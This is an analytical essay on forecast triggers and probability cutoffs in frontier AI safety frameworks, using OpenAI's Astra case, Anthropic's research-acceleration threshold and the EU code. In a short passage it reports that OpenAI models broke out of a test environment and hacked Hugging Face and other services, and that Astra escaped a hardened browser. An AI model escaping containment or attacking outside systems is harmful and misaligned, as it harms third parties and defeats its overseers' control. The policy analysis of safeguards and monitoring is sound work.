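# Pre-registered forecasting protocols and probability cutoffs in AI safety commitments

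## Observed and forecast triggers for AI safeguards

A forecast trigger is a clause in an AI safety commitment that requires a developer to act when a forecasting procedure, written down in advance, puts the probability of a dangerous capability at or above a stated level. None of the large developers' published safety frameworks appears to contain a complete forecast trigger. In these frameworks, developers make a simpler promise to act after testing an existing model. Experience with that promise provides most of the case for forecasting and much of the case against it.

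### If-then commitments and the tests behind them

The simpler promise is an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If an AI model has capability X, the developer will delay deployment or development until risk mitigations Y are in place. In Karnofsky's example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (say, above 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The mitigations must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

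A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a commitment requires stronger safeguards. Karnofsky uses a less common name, "tripwire capability." OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

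Developers cannot safely test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by giving it to determined novices and seeing whether they manage to build a weapon. They use stand-ins instead, ranging from laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute to sets of written questions. These are usually easier than building the weapon, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that indicates a possible crossing. It can follow them with "deep dives", such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies, and a group of company leaders then weighs the results. The company treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better prompting or tools may later draw more out of the same model.

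OpenAI runs these tests before deployment. If its forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk before release, it tests earlier, on a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training).

An observed trigger is a condition met when tests of an existing model indicate that it has crossed a threshold or cannot rule this out. In practice, the second condition has mattered more. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers that applied stronger safeguards as a precaution in 2025, because early warning tests had gone off or because they could not exclude a crossing. One of them, Anthropic, activated its stricter tier in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) later wrote of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the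 risk was high. Slower studies did not resolve the question either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time researchers finished them.

### The Astra case

The clearest example of an observed trigger so far concerns cybersecurity. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI was developing a model called Astra.

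- 7 August 2026. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the evidence came from tests "over the past few days" and expert assessments, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls. A White House official, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration of its plans to delay the release.
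- 18 August. Some Astra training and testing now met the new requirements, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put "a significant number of workloads" still on hold until engineers had moved them to the stronger security. Monitoring alone was costing roughly 20% of the computing power that went into the model activity under watch. The company was also rewriting the framework itself, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.
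- 1 September. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence: a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, two unknown flaws that Astra found and used during a second, fresher test, and a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host machine.
- 3 September. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with the added monitoring that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. Only a small group of "alpha testers" would at first have full access to its cyber abilities, Fortune (2026) had reported two days before.

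OpenAI attributes some of its actions in the same weeks to a separate incident rather than to the trigger. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Astra was not involved. OpenAI says it responded to that incident by immediately stopping certain model runs in its research clusters and pausing some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It attributes the strictest security tier for Astra and the monitoring of all Astra activity that involves tools to the finding of 7 August.

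The distinction between observed and forecast triggers is not clear-cut here. OpenAI presented the two developments as jointly adding urgency, and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August while the company raised its standards for the safety and security of the training environment, which could have been a response to either development. Fortune reported that the release was some weeks late "because everything was paused". The 27 days between the first announcement and the release therefore do not measure how long the trigger delayed Astra.

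The commitment worked in one respect. OpenAI did not release the model until it judged the safeguards sufficient, and the "cannot rule out" standard let it act 25 days before it had a firm determination. But the Critical level calls for safeguards during development, and OpenAI already had the model and was using it internally when it concluded that such a model needed stricter isolation. How long Astra had had the capability by then is not public.

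The public record does not show whether a forecast would have given earlier warning. OpenAI's announcements about Astra include no advance forecast of its cyber ability, so it is impossible to tell whether a forecast probability would have reached any particular cutoff.

### Lead time

The important quantity here is lead time, the time a developer needs to put the required safeguards in place once work on them starts. For Astra, some of the work took weeks, but other safeguards take far longer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers protection against the world's most capable state hackers. It lists requirements, including building facilities and buying hardware, that a developer has to plan years ahead, which is more notice than any test of a finished model can give.

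In an invented example, a company trains one model for 180 days. The capability threshold is 50% success on a sealed set of 100 tasks, which neither the model nor the people training it have seen. The safeguards take 90 days to build. Every 30 days the company tests a checkpoint and makes a forecast.

Suppose the model crosses the capability threshold on day 150 and a test detects it that day. If work on the safeguards starts then, they will be ready on day 240, two months after training was due to end. For those 90 days, the company can either stop or keep working with a dangerous model under incomplete safeguards. To have the safeguards ready by day 150, it would have had to start on day 60, when no checkpoint yet had the capability for a test to detect.

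Most if-then commitments call for the developer to stop if a trigger is reached before the required safeguards are ready. If the developer does halt, a late trigger loses the developer time and money more than it reduces anyone's safety. However, the model's weights still exist during the halt and can be stolen. Karnofsky's version of the commitment therefore says that a developer who cannot protect such a model should not even store it. Companies under competitive pressure also tend to drop promises to halt for a long time. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if capabilities outran its ability to control them, and Axios reported that it rolled back this commitment in February 2026.

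Developers can also add a buffer by setting the trigger below the true threshold, so that they act when the capability is near. In the example run, the company might act at 30% success instead of 50%. Whether this leaves enough time depends on how fast the score rises. If it gains six percentage points every 30 days, going from 30% to 50% takes 100 days, and the safeguards are ready with ten days to spare. If it multiplies by 1.6 every 30 days, the same rise takes about 33 days, and the safeguards are almost two months late. A fixed buffer therefore relies on a guess about how fast the score will rise, so developers who use one are already forecasting, though they usually don't write the forecast down.

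### The form of a forecast trigger

A forecast trigger makes the guess explicit. Its general form is: if a registered protocol gives a probability of a crossing within the horizon at or above the cutoff, the developer takes action A. In symbols, with T the day of the crossing, t the day of the forecast, H the horizon and c the cutoff,

$$P_t(t < T \le t + H) \ge c \;\Rightarrow\; A.$$

This form is a proposal, assembled for analysis; no company has adopted it. It has five parts.

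1. The event. In the example run this is a checkpoint that solves at least 50 of the 100 sealed tasks before the horizon runs out.
2. The protocol, meaning the full written forecasting procedure: which data go in, what method turns them into a probability, how it treats uncertainty, on which days the company runs it, and what counts as an exception. Registration means lodging this document, with proof of its date, before the data exist.
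3. The cutoff, a single number. Where to put it depends mainly on what a false alarm costs compared with a late start.
4. The revision rule. The forecast on day 60 may reach the cutoff and the forecast on day 90 may fall below it, and the company has to have said beforehand what it does then.
5. The proof. Outsiders need some way to check that the protocol is older than the scores, and that the company ran it as written.

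The forecast horizon has to cover both the time needed to build safeguards and the interval between forecasts. If building takes 90 days and the company forecasts every 30 days, the horizon has to be 120 days for every crossing to fall within a forecast made at least 90 days earlier. For example, a crossing on day 149 requires building to start by day 59, and the last forecast before then is on day 30, 119 days before the crossing. A forecast made after training begins can't give 90 days' notice of a crossing in the first 90 days of the run, so the company would have to make its first forecast before training starts.

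Action A can be something other than a halt, such as starting the 90-day build in the example run. The observed trigger can also stay in force, so that a crossing nobody forecast still stops the work.

### Forecasts and disagreement about the future

If-then commitments became popular because people who disagree about the future of AI could sign the same one. Putting a probability into the trigger brings that disagreement back, and better drafting cannot prevent this. Karnofsky explains in the Carnegie Endowment primer that people who expect a dangerous capability soon can expect important safeguards soon, while those who expect it late or never are agreeing to little more than running some tests. A 2025 request for proposals from the funder Open Philanthropy likewise describes the approach as compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*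 (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the use of tests as "tripwires rather than forecasts" as the attraction of the whole approach.

Expert timelines differ by orders of magnitude, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Open Philanthropy cites a 2023 survey of machine learning experts in which the median date for a 50% chance of automating all tasks was 2048. For automating all occupations, a nearly identical question, the median was 2120, 72 years later. Both examples concern broad, long-range questions, and forecasting one test score over the next 120 days is a much more modest task. Still, Open Philanthropy says that even in the short range, evaluators can see what models do today but "struggle to predict what they'll be capable of tomorrow".

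People can agree on a procedure without agreeing on its result. Someone who puts the chance of crossing a threshold at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% can settle, before training starts, which scores to use, which method to apply and which number counts as an alarm. Both can accept the procedure because the sceptic expects low forecasts and little expense, while the worried party expects an early start on safeguards. The same bargain made if-then commitments attractive. Observed triggers have always been disputable too. Mengesha and colleagues point out that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action, and Anthropic's zone of ambiguity is an example.

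The reply has merit, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the choice of forecasting method can decide the result. Suppose the model in the example run scores 10% on day 30 and 16% on day 60. A straight line through those points reaches only 40% on day 180, so it does not cross the 50% threshold during the run. A curve that multiplies by 1.6 every 30 days fits the same points and reaches 50% around day 133. Anyone can calculate which curve gives the result they want, so the parties may present a disagreement about the future as one about statistics. Registration stops a company from choosing the curve after seeing the scores, but people can still choose it beforehand for the answer they expect it to give.

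The second weakness is that when a forecast trigger fires, a sceptic has no event to observe. With an observed trigger, events eventually settle some of the argument, because a sceptic can watch Astra break out of a browser. If a forecast fires on day 60, a sceptic who agreed to the procedure in good faith has to pay for safeguards against an ability that no model has shown, based on a method the sceptic may have decided was wrong. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty about test results made for "a weak external case" for wider action, even though those results came from real models. A probability alone will probably persuade even fewer people. That is a reason to attach smaller actions to the forecast, such as starting the build, and to leave the halt to the observed trigger.

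## Forecast clauses in current safety frameworks and rules

Several published texts already contain parts of a forecast trigger. The European Union's code of practice requires AI companies to estimate when their models will reach the next level of danger. Google sets alerts meant to trigger before a model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic's policy lets the company declare one threshold met based on what it expects future models to do, and it did so in November 2026.

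The clauses can be compared on six points: the event each concerns, the time horizon, the method that produces the forecast, how high the probability must be, what the company must then do, and who may change the clause. None of these texts gives a number for the required probability.

### Timeline estimates in the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of serious harm on a large scale. A company can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that it complies, although this is not conclusive evidence. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out what companies that sign it must do about safety.

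The company writes a safety framework that divides each major risk into measurable tiers of model capability, with at least one tier above any the model has reached. Measure 1.1 requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The company has to justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties. Under Measure 3.5, the company has to use its best efforts to collect data for these estimates by monitoring its models after release. In March 2026 a taskforce on the code discussed twice-yearly aggregate forecasts, which would give each company an outside figure to compare with its own.

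Whether a company chooses a range or a distribution makes a large difference to what anyone can do with the estimate. Let F(d) be the probability, estimated on day 0, that the crossing happens by day d. If day t arrives without a crossing and without any other news, the probability of a crossing in the next H days is

$$\frac{F(t+H)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}.$$

Suppose the company estimates, before the example run starts, that the probability of a crossing is 10% by day 60, 25% by day 120 and 45% by day 180. On day 0, the probability of a crossing within the next 120 days is 25%. On day 60, if no crossing has occurred, it is 35/90, or about 39%. A forecast trigger could use these figures directly. A range such as "four to eighteen months" would satisfy Measure 1.1 equally well but doesn't provide any of these probabilities.

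Measure 4.2 requires a company to act if the risks from a model are unacceptable, or if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that they soon will be. Before it proceeds, the company must make sure that the risks are acceptable and will remain so. It can restrict or withhold the model and add safeguards, and it must repeat the risk assessment.

Measure 4.2 comes close to a forecast trigger, since it combines a future event, a short horizon and a duty to act before the event. But its event is the risk from a particular model becoming unacceptable, whereas the timeline estimate in Measure 1.1 is about when a company will have a model above a certain tier. A company with good safeguards can pass a tier while keeping the risk acceptable, so an estimate that the next tier is two months away does not by itself oblige the company to do anything.

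If the safeguards for that tier took three months to build, the company could hardly deny that an unacceptable risk was foreseeable. But this argument requires an estimate of how long the safeguards take to build, and Measure 1.1 requires only a high-level description of the safeguards for each tier. Adding that estimate would connect the two measures.

Companies also have a lot of freedom over revisions. They must keep their estimates up to date and, once a model is on the market, reassess the whole framework at least every twelve months, or earlier if they have grounds to think it inadequate. Each update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. A company that did only the yearly review could finish a 180-day training run with the estimate it started with.

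Signatories and regulators also recognise that information about future developments may change. This is sensible, since companies that faced penalties for wrong forecasts would make vague ones. But when companies judge whether a risk is acceptable, the code requires them to leave a safety margin that accounts for later capability improvements and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A company that has repeatedly expected dangerous capabilities to arrive later than they did should therefore leave a wider margin, though the code gives no formula for this.

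### Alarms below the threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Below each one, Google sets an "alert threshold" using test results, expert assessments and other information. Google makes its forecast when it sets this alert threshold, since a model that reaches it may reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment.

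This is an observed trigger with a buffer. Setting the buffer's size requires a forecast, because the buffer has to cover how much a model could improve between assessments.

The two growth patterns from the example run show how much this matters. With the threshold at 50%, the alarm has to sit at or below the following scores:

| What the alarm has to allow for | Gain of 6 points per 30 days | Growth of 1.6 times per 30 days |
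|---|---:|---:|
| 30 days between assessments | 44% | 31% |
| 90 days between assessments | 32% | 12% |
| 30 days between assessments, plus 90 days to build safeguards | 26% | 8% |

Google says it aims to avoid missing a crossing between assessments, an aim that corresponds to the first two rows. A company that also wants its safeguards ready in time needs the much lower alarms in the last row.

The forecast's horizon is also uncertain because the interval between assessments depends on Google's release schedule. Google makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version has materially greater capabilities that could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. The company says it may test more often or adjust its alarms if progress is fast enough to make the buffer inadequate.

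When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, consults experts as needed and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually centre on safeguards. But if Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still "distant" from the critical level, it may update the alert threshold instead.

A good reason to allow this is that developers often find that a test was easier than they thought. An alarm tied to such a test would go off for every new model until people ignored it. Anthropic's quick biology tests had roughly reached this state when most of its models could pass them.

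Google makes the decision after the alarm has gone off, when it knows what it would have to give up to respond, and the framework gives no measure of "distant". One possible remedy, which Google has not adopted, is to name a harder second test in advance, along with the score below which the company may reset the alarm. That would leave Google less room to explain away a valid alarm while still letting it correct mistakes.

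Google also says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards future models will need, so it may choose the specific measures only when a model reaches the critical level, though it applies some safeguards earlier where appropriate. If engineers do not know what to build until then, a warning 120 days earlier gives them little to start on.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and a capability threshold, a requirement the company later dropped. A year after that version, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not confidently make such predictions, so it had relied on observation and "rough predictions". The company thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need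 quantitative predictions later.

Version 2, from October 2024, replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's capabilities and its results on the same tests. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be.

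That is a fair objection to the number six, but a weaker one to writing forecasts down. A company that can't confidently predict the right buffer can still record a wide probability distribution and later compare it with what happened. Informal estimates are harder to score, and after two years of them there is no public record of how good Anthropic's forecasts were.

The same revision also shows how a company can act on an early warning without a halt, which is a more useful precedent. Anthropic had treated a certain level of autonomous ability as a threshold that required stronger safeguards. The revision made this level a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would run more tests and speed up preparation of the safeguards.

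OpenAI has used forecasts in a less structured way. Its first framework, from 2023, required tighter security when a model had reached a High level of risk or when the company forecast that it would. The current framework has a narrower provision, under which OpenAI tests a model earlier if it forecasts severe risk before release.

In December 2025 OpenAI also said that it was planning as if each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity. This effectively sets the probability cutoff near zero, since the company prepares for a model to reach that level however unlikely it is. No one has to agree on a forecast, and the burden is tolerable if the same safeguards can be reused for later models. But the assumption covers only the High level, and eight months later the question about Astra was whether it had reached the higher, Critical level.

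### Anthropic's expected doubling

Google and Anthropic each have a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Google's requires that its models have "been used to accelerate AI development", resulting in a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's can also be met by a forecast, because it requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities, subject to several conditions.

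- The doubling is relative to two baselines, both for periods without significant AI contributions to research. One is the rate Anthropic would expect, and the other is the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models.
- It has to be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
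- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

A doubled rate means two years of ordinary progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. This is a more demanding standard than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. A company also meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

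Anthropic used the word "expect" within months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traced the change through successive versions of the prospectus for the company's stock-market flotation. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

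One day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which stated that the model did not appear to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the one in the safety report is about a single model, while the other is about where the company's research is heading.

This is the nearest thing so far to a forecast trigger that has fired. A company might want such a trigger because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for the scores to show a doubled pace will find out late. But Anthropic's announcement leaves most of the six questions open. The company did not name the future models it had in mind, say how much acceleration it expected or when, or give a probability. It also had not registered a method beforehand that an outsider could have used to predict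 the result.

The missing probability matters here because the evidence was close to the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

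METR also did its own study of the pace of research at the company. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found a pace roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

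If the best estimate is two and the uncertainty is about equal on both sides, there is around a 50% chance that the true figure is at least two. This is only an illustration, because METR's baseline differs somewhat from Anthropic's. Evidence like this would have easily met a 20% cutoff but fallen well short of an 80% one. "Expect" could reasonably mean anything from "more likely than not" to "almost certain", so careful people who agreed about the evidence could disagree about whether Anthropic had met its own threshold.

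Under the policy, Anthropic plans at this point to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, and systematically assess its models' behaviour. It also plans to improve its internal search for ways around its safeguards and publish risk reports. In the November filing, the company said only that it was still "evaluating the implications".

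Some of this work began long before November, though, without any trigger. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, many with target dates, and had launched its ambitious security projects by April 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record another goal, set in February and due by 1 January 2027, which was to match or beat the outside participants in its bug bounties at finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards. The company had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and it finished on 6 October, five weeks before it declared the threshold met.

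A dated roadmap is a workable alternative to a forecast trigger. It starts the work early and avoids arguments about probabilities. Its weakness is that the dates do not automatically move earlier if a capability arrives sooner than the company assumed when it set them.

### How firmly the clauses bind

Anthropic has weakened the strong promise in its policy and now gives a forecast much more weight than the weak forecasts in earlier versions had. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's promise to pause dated from the original version.

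In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It calls its roadmap goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals", on which it will grade itself openly.

Anthropic's main reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also found that lists of specific safeguards for future models were too rigid, and it says it cannot yet describe in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges as a drawback that companies may have very different ideas of what a good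 risk assessment looks like.

The argument about competitors has some force against a promise to halt, but much less against a promise to start building safeguards when a forecast reaches a stated level. Starting early costs money and takes engineers away from other work, but the company keeps training and does not fall behind its competitors. Competition therefore does not explain why the forecast clauses lack probabilities and horizons. The difficulty of forecasting is a better explanation, though the EU code shows that it is at least possible to ask a company for a distribution.

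Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, depending on what its competitors do. If it has developed or "will imminently develop" a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The delay lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own are worse. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that would be no more burdensome for Anthropic, it will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

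These clauses also contain forecasts about Anthropic's next model and its competitors' models. The forecast about competitors is harder because AI companies keep much of their research secret. Clear evidence that none of them is about to catch up will be rare, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its promise to delay when it is ahead may therefore seldom apply, even if it is ahead.

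The November announcement makes this even less clear. The promises refer to "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the research threshold. The company has said that the threshold is met, but also that its newest released model does not seem to have met it. The words "will imminently develop" would seem to cover the forecast if it is about a model that will arrive shortly, but would not if the model is a year away.

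*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development. Anthropic's plans for the research threshold do not require such a pause. Its policy leaves the company free to pause whenever it thinks this is right, and states that it would strongly consider doing so even where no promise applies. The episode is evidence that a company may do more than its written commitments require, but not that the forecast clause caused the pause.

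Google's framework also takes competitors into account. When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. Google reasons that if a similar model with few safeguards is already available, releasing another adds little risk. It may also accept a lower level of security than it recommends if that level matches the security of comparable models. Its justification, which resembles Anthropic's, is that some safeguards help society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

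Clauses of this kind complicate a forecast trigger because whether a crossing requires action then depends partly on what other companies will have released by that date. The company has to forecast its rivals' releases and safeguards as well as its own model's test score. It could avoid this by using the comparison only when it decides whether to release a model, and starting work on safeguards whatever its competitors do.

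Critics worry more about what companies do when a clause becomes inconvenient than about any particular clause. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Mowshowitz also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. The criticism is therefore that a threshold does little to constrain a company that honours it only when it would have acted anyway, not that companies are indifferent to risk.

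Forecast triggers are especially exposed to this problem, because they fire while the model in hand still seems harmless.

The companies have wide powers to change their own rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company. Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

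Anthropic revised the research threshold twice between the February rewrite and the November announcement. In April it clarified that the threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it excluded cases where progress is no faster than before but would have been far slower without AI. A forecast made in March would therefore have been hard to score in November, though both changes have reasonable explanations and the company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". According to Anthropic, version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December.

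Google reviews its framework at least once a year and may change its thresholds, tests and safeguards after an internal review. The EU code is firmer in that a company cannot rewrite Measure 4.2, but the measure applies to tiers, timeline estimates and criteria for acceptable risk that the company writes itself.

The table compares the main clauses now in use.

| Clause | Event | Horizon | Method | Probability | Action | Who may change it |
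|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Measure 1.1 | The company has a model above the highest tier reached so far | Open | The company's choice, with reasons | No cutoff; a distribution is optional | Put the estimate in the framework and keep it up to date | The company, with a changelog |
| EU code, Measure 4.2 | The risk from a model becomes unacceptable | "Soon" | Not fixed | "Reasonably foreseeable" | Make the risk acceptable before proceeding | The company sets the risk criteria but cannot change the duty |
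| Google, alert thresholds | A model reaches a critical capability level | Until the next full assessment | Tests, expert judgement and other information | None | Assess the model and draw up a response plan, or reset the alarm | Google, after internal review |
| Anthropic, research threshold | AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | None | Not fixed | "Expect" | Security research, monitoring, further testing and risk reports | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust |
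| OpenAI, early testing | A model poses a severe risk before release | Until release | Forecasts and threat models | None | Test a checkpoint during training | OpenAI |

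## Defining the event whose probability is forecast

Nobody can check a forecast that gives a 30% probability of "dangerous cyber capability" until the company defines the term. Two people who read it differently can give different probabilities even if they agree on the facts, and they will still disagree about whether the event happened when the forecast period ends. The company therefore needs to define the event precisely enough that outsiders who see the evidence would agree on whether it happened.

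Developers did not write their early thresholds with forecasting in mind. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) quotes phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" and points out that they leave a lot of room for interpretation. This vagueness did little harm while models failed even easy tests, but it matters more once models start to pass. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists among its open questions how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

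The brief compares several kinds of threshold, which differ a lot in how well they suit forecasting. Computing power is easy to measure, but the company decides how much to use, so forecasting it means little more than restating the training plan. Risk, such as the yearly chance of a disaster of a given size, is closest to what people care about, but nobody can observe it afterwards, since a year without a disaster is compatible with a risk of 1% and with a risk of 20%. Capability is a compromise, because a test can show whether the threshold was reached and the link to harm is reasonably direct.

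For the example run, an invented definition might read as follows.

> Within 134 days of the forecast, the company has the weights of at least one model, including any saved checkpoint, that solves an average of at least 50 of the 100 sealed tasks over three runs. The model may use the best tools the company sells or uses itself, and up to $1,000 of computing per task. A named outside evaluator rules on the result. If the company skips a scheduled test, the event counts as having happened.

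Each part of this is there because of a case that would otherwise end in a dispute.

### A test score or the ability behind it

The definition uses a score, although people are worried about the ability to do harm. Suppose the model solves 55 tasks, but a later study finds that novices who use it still can't complete the dangerous project. The crossing still happened under the definition. If the event were the ability itself, the company and its critics could argue about the study for a year, and the forecaster can't be judged on a forecast that nobody can settle.

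The gap between score and ability gets smaller as the test gets harder. Karnofsky proposes writing down a "limit eval" for each threshold, meaning the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. One example is having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passes might still not be dangerous in the real world, but the developer would have no practical way left to find out, so Karnofsky suggests acting as if it probably is. Tests that are easier to run can replace the limit eval if any model able to pass the limit eval would also pass them.

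The opposite error is worse. A model might solve only 30 of the sealed tasks while the company's own engineers are already using it for the dangerous activity. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) distinguishes between exploring what a model can do and showing that it can do no more. To show that it can do no more, testers have to keep giving it harder tasks until it fails. Painter, who is policy director at METR, expected this to become difficult for almost every kind of threat, and suggested that some triggers might have to rest on usage data or incident reports instead. In the example run, the observed trigger could include such evidence and stop the work. The company would then replace the sealed tasks for later forecasts, but it should still score the old forecasts against the old tasks, because otherwise it could rescue a bad forecast by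 changing the test.

Chance also affects the score. A model with a 45% chance of solving each task will solve 50 or more in about 18% of single runs. If the company ran the test five times and counted the best result, the chance of reaching 50 would rise to about 64%. If it averaged three runs instead, the chance would be about 5%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is not true of real tasks, but they show why a definition that gives only the pass mark is incomplete.

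### Which models count

A forecast about "this training run" is easier to make than one about every model the company might have, but the company can also evade it more easily. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the company ends the run on day 140, when the model is at 46%. It then uses the last checkpoint to start a run with a different name, which passes 50% on day 170. The company now has the dangerous model, even though the event "this run crosses the threshold" never happened.

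The broader wording, any model whose weights the company holds, closes this gap. It also fits the purpose of the safeguards, which have to be ready whichever run produces the model. However, forecasters must then allow for runs that the company has barely planned. The definition excludes competitors' models because the company can neither test their unreleased versions nor build safeguards around them.

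### Tools, computing and effort

The hardest case is a model that crosses the threshold without any change to its weights. Suppose training ends on day 180 with a model that solves 44 tasks. On day 210 engineers give it better software for planning and checking its work, and it solves 55. A definition that fixed the tools as they were on day 0 would not count this as a crossing, although anyone using the model could see that it had crossed the threshold.

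AI models commonly improve by reasoning for longer when they are used. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI mostly assumed progress would come from larger-scale pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, just as companies were turning to "reasoning" at the time of use. A model that reasons for longer uses more computing for each answer, so its score depends partly on how much computing the tester allows.

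It therefore makes sense to allow whatever tools the company has on the day of the test. The day-210 upgrade then produces a crossing on day 210, which counts for the forecast made on day 90 but not for the one made on day 60, whose horizon ended on day 194. Under this rule, the company has to retest models it has kept when its tools improve, and keep forecasting after training ends for as long as it holds the weights.

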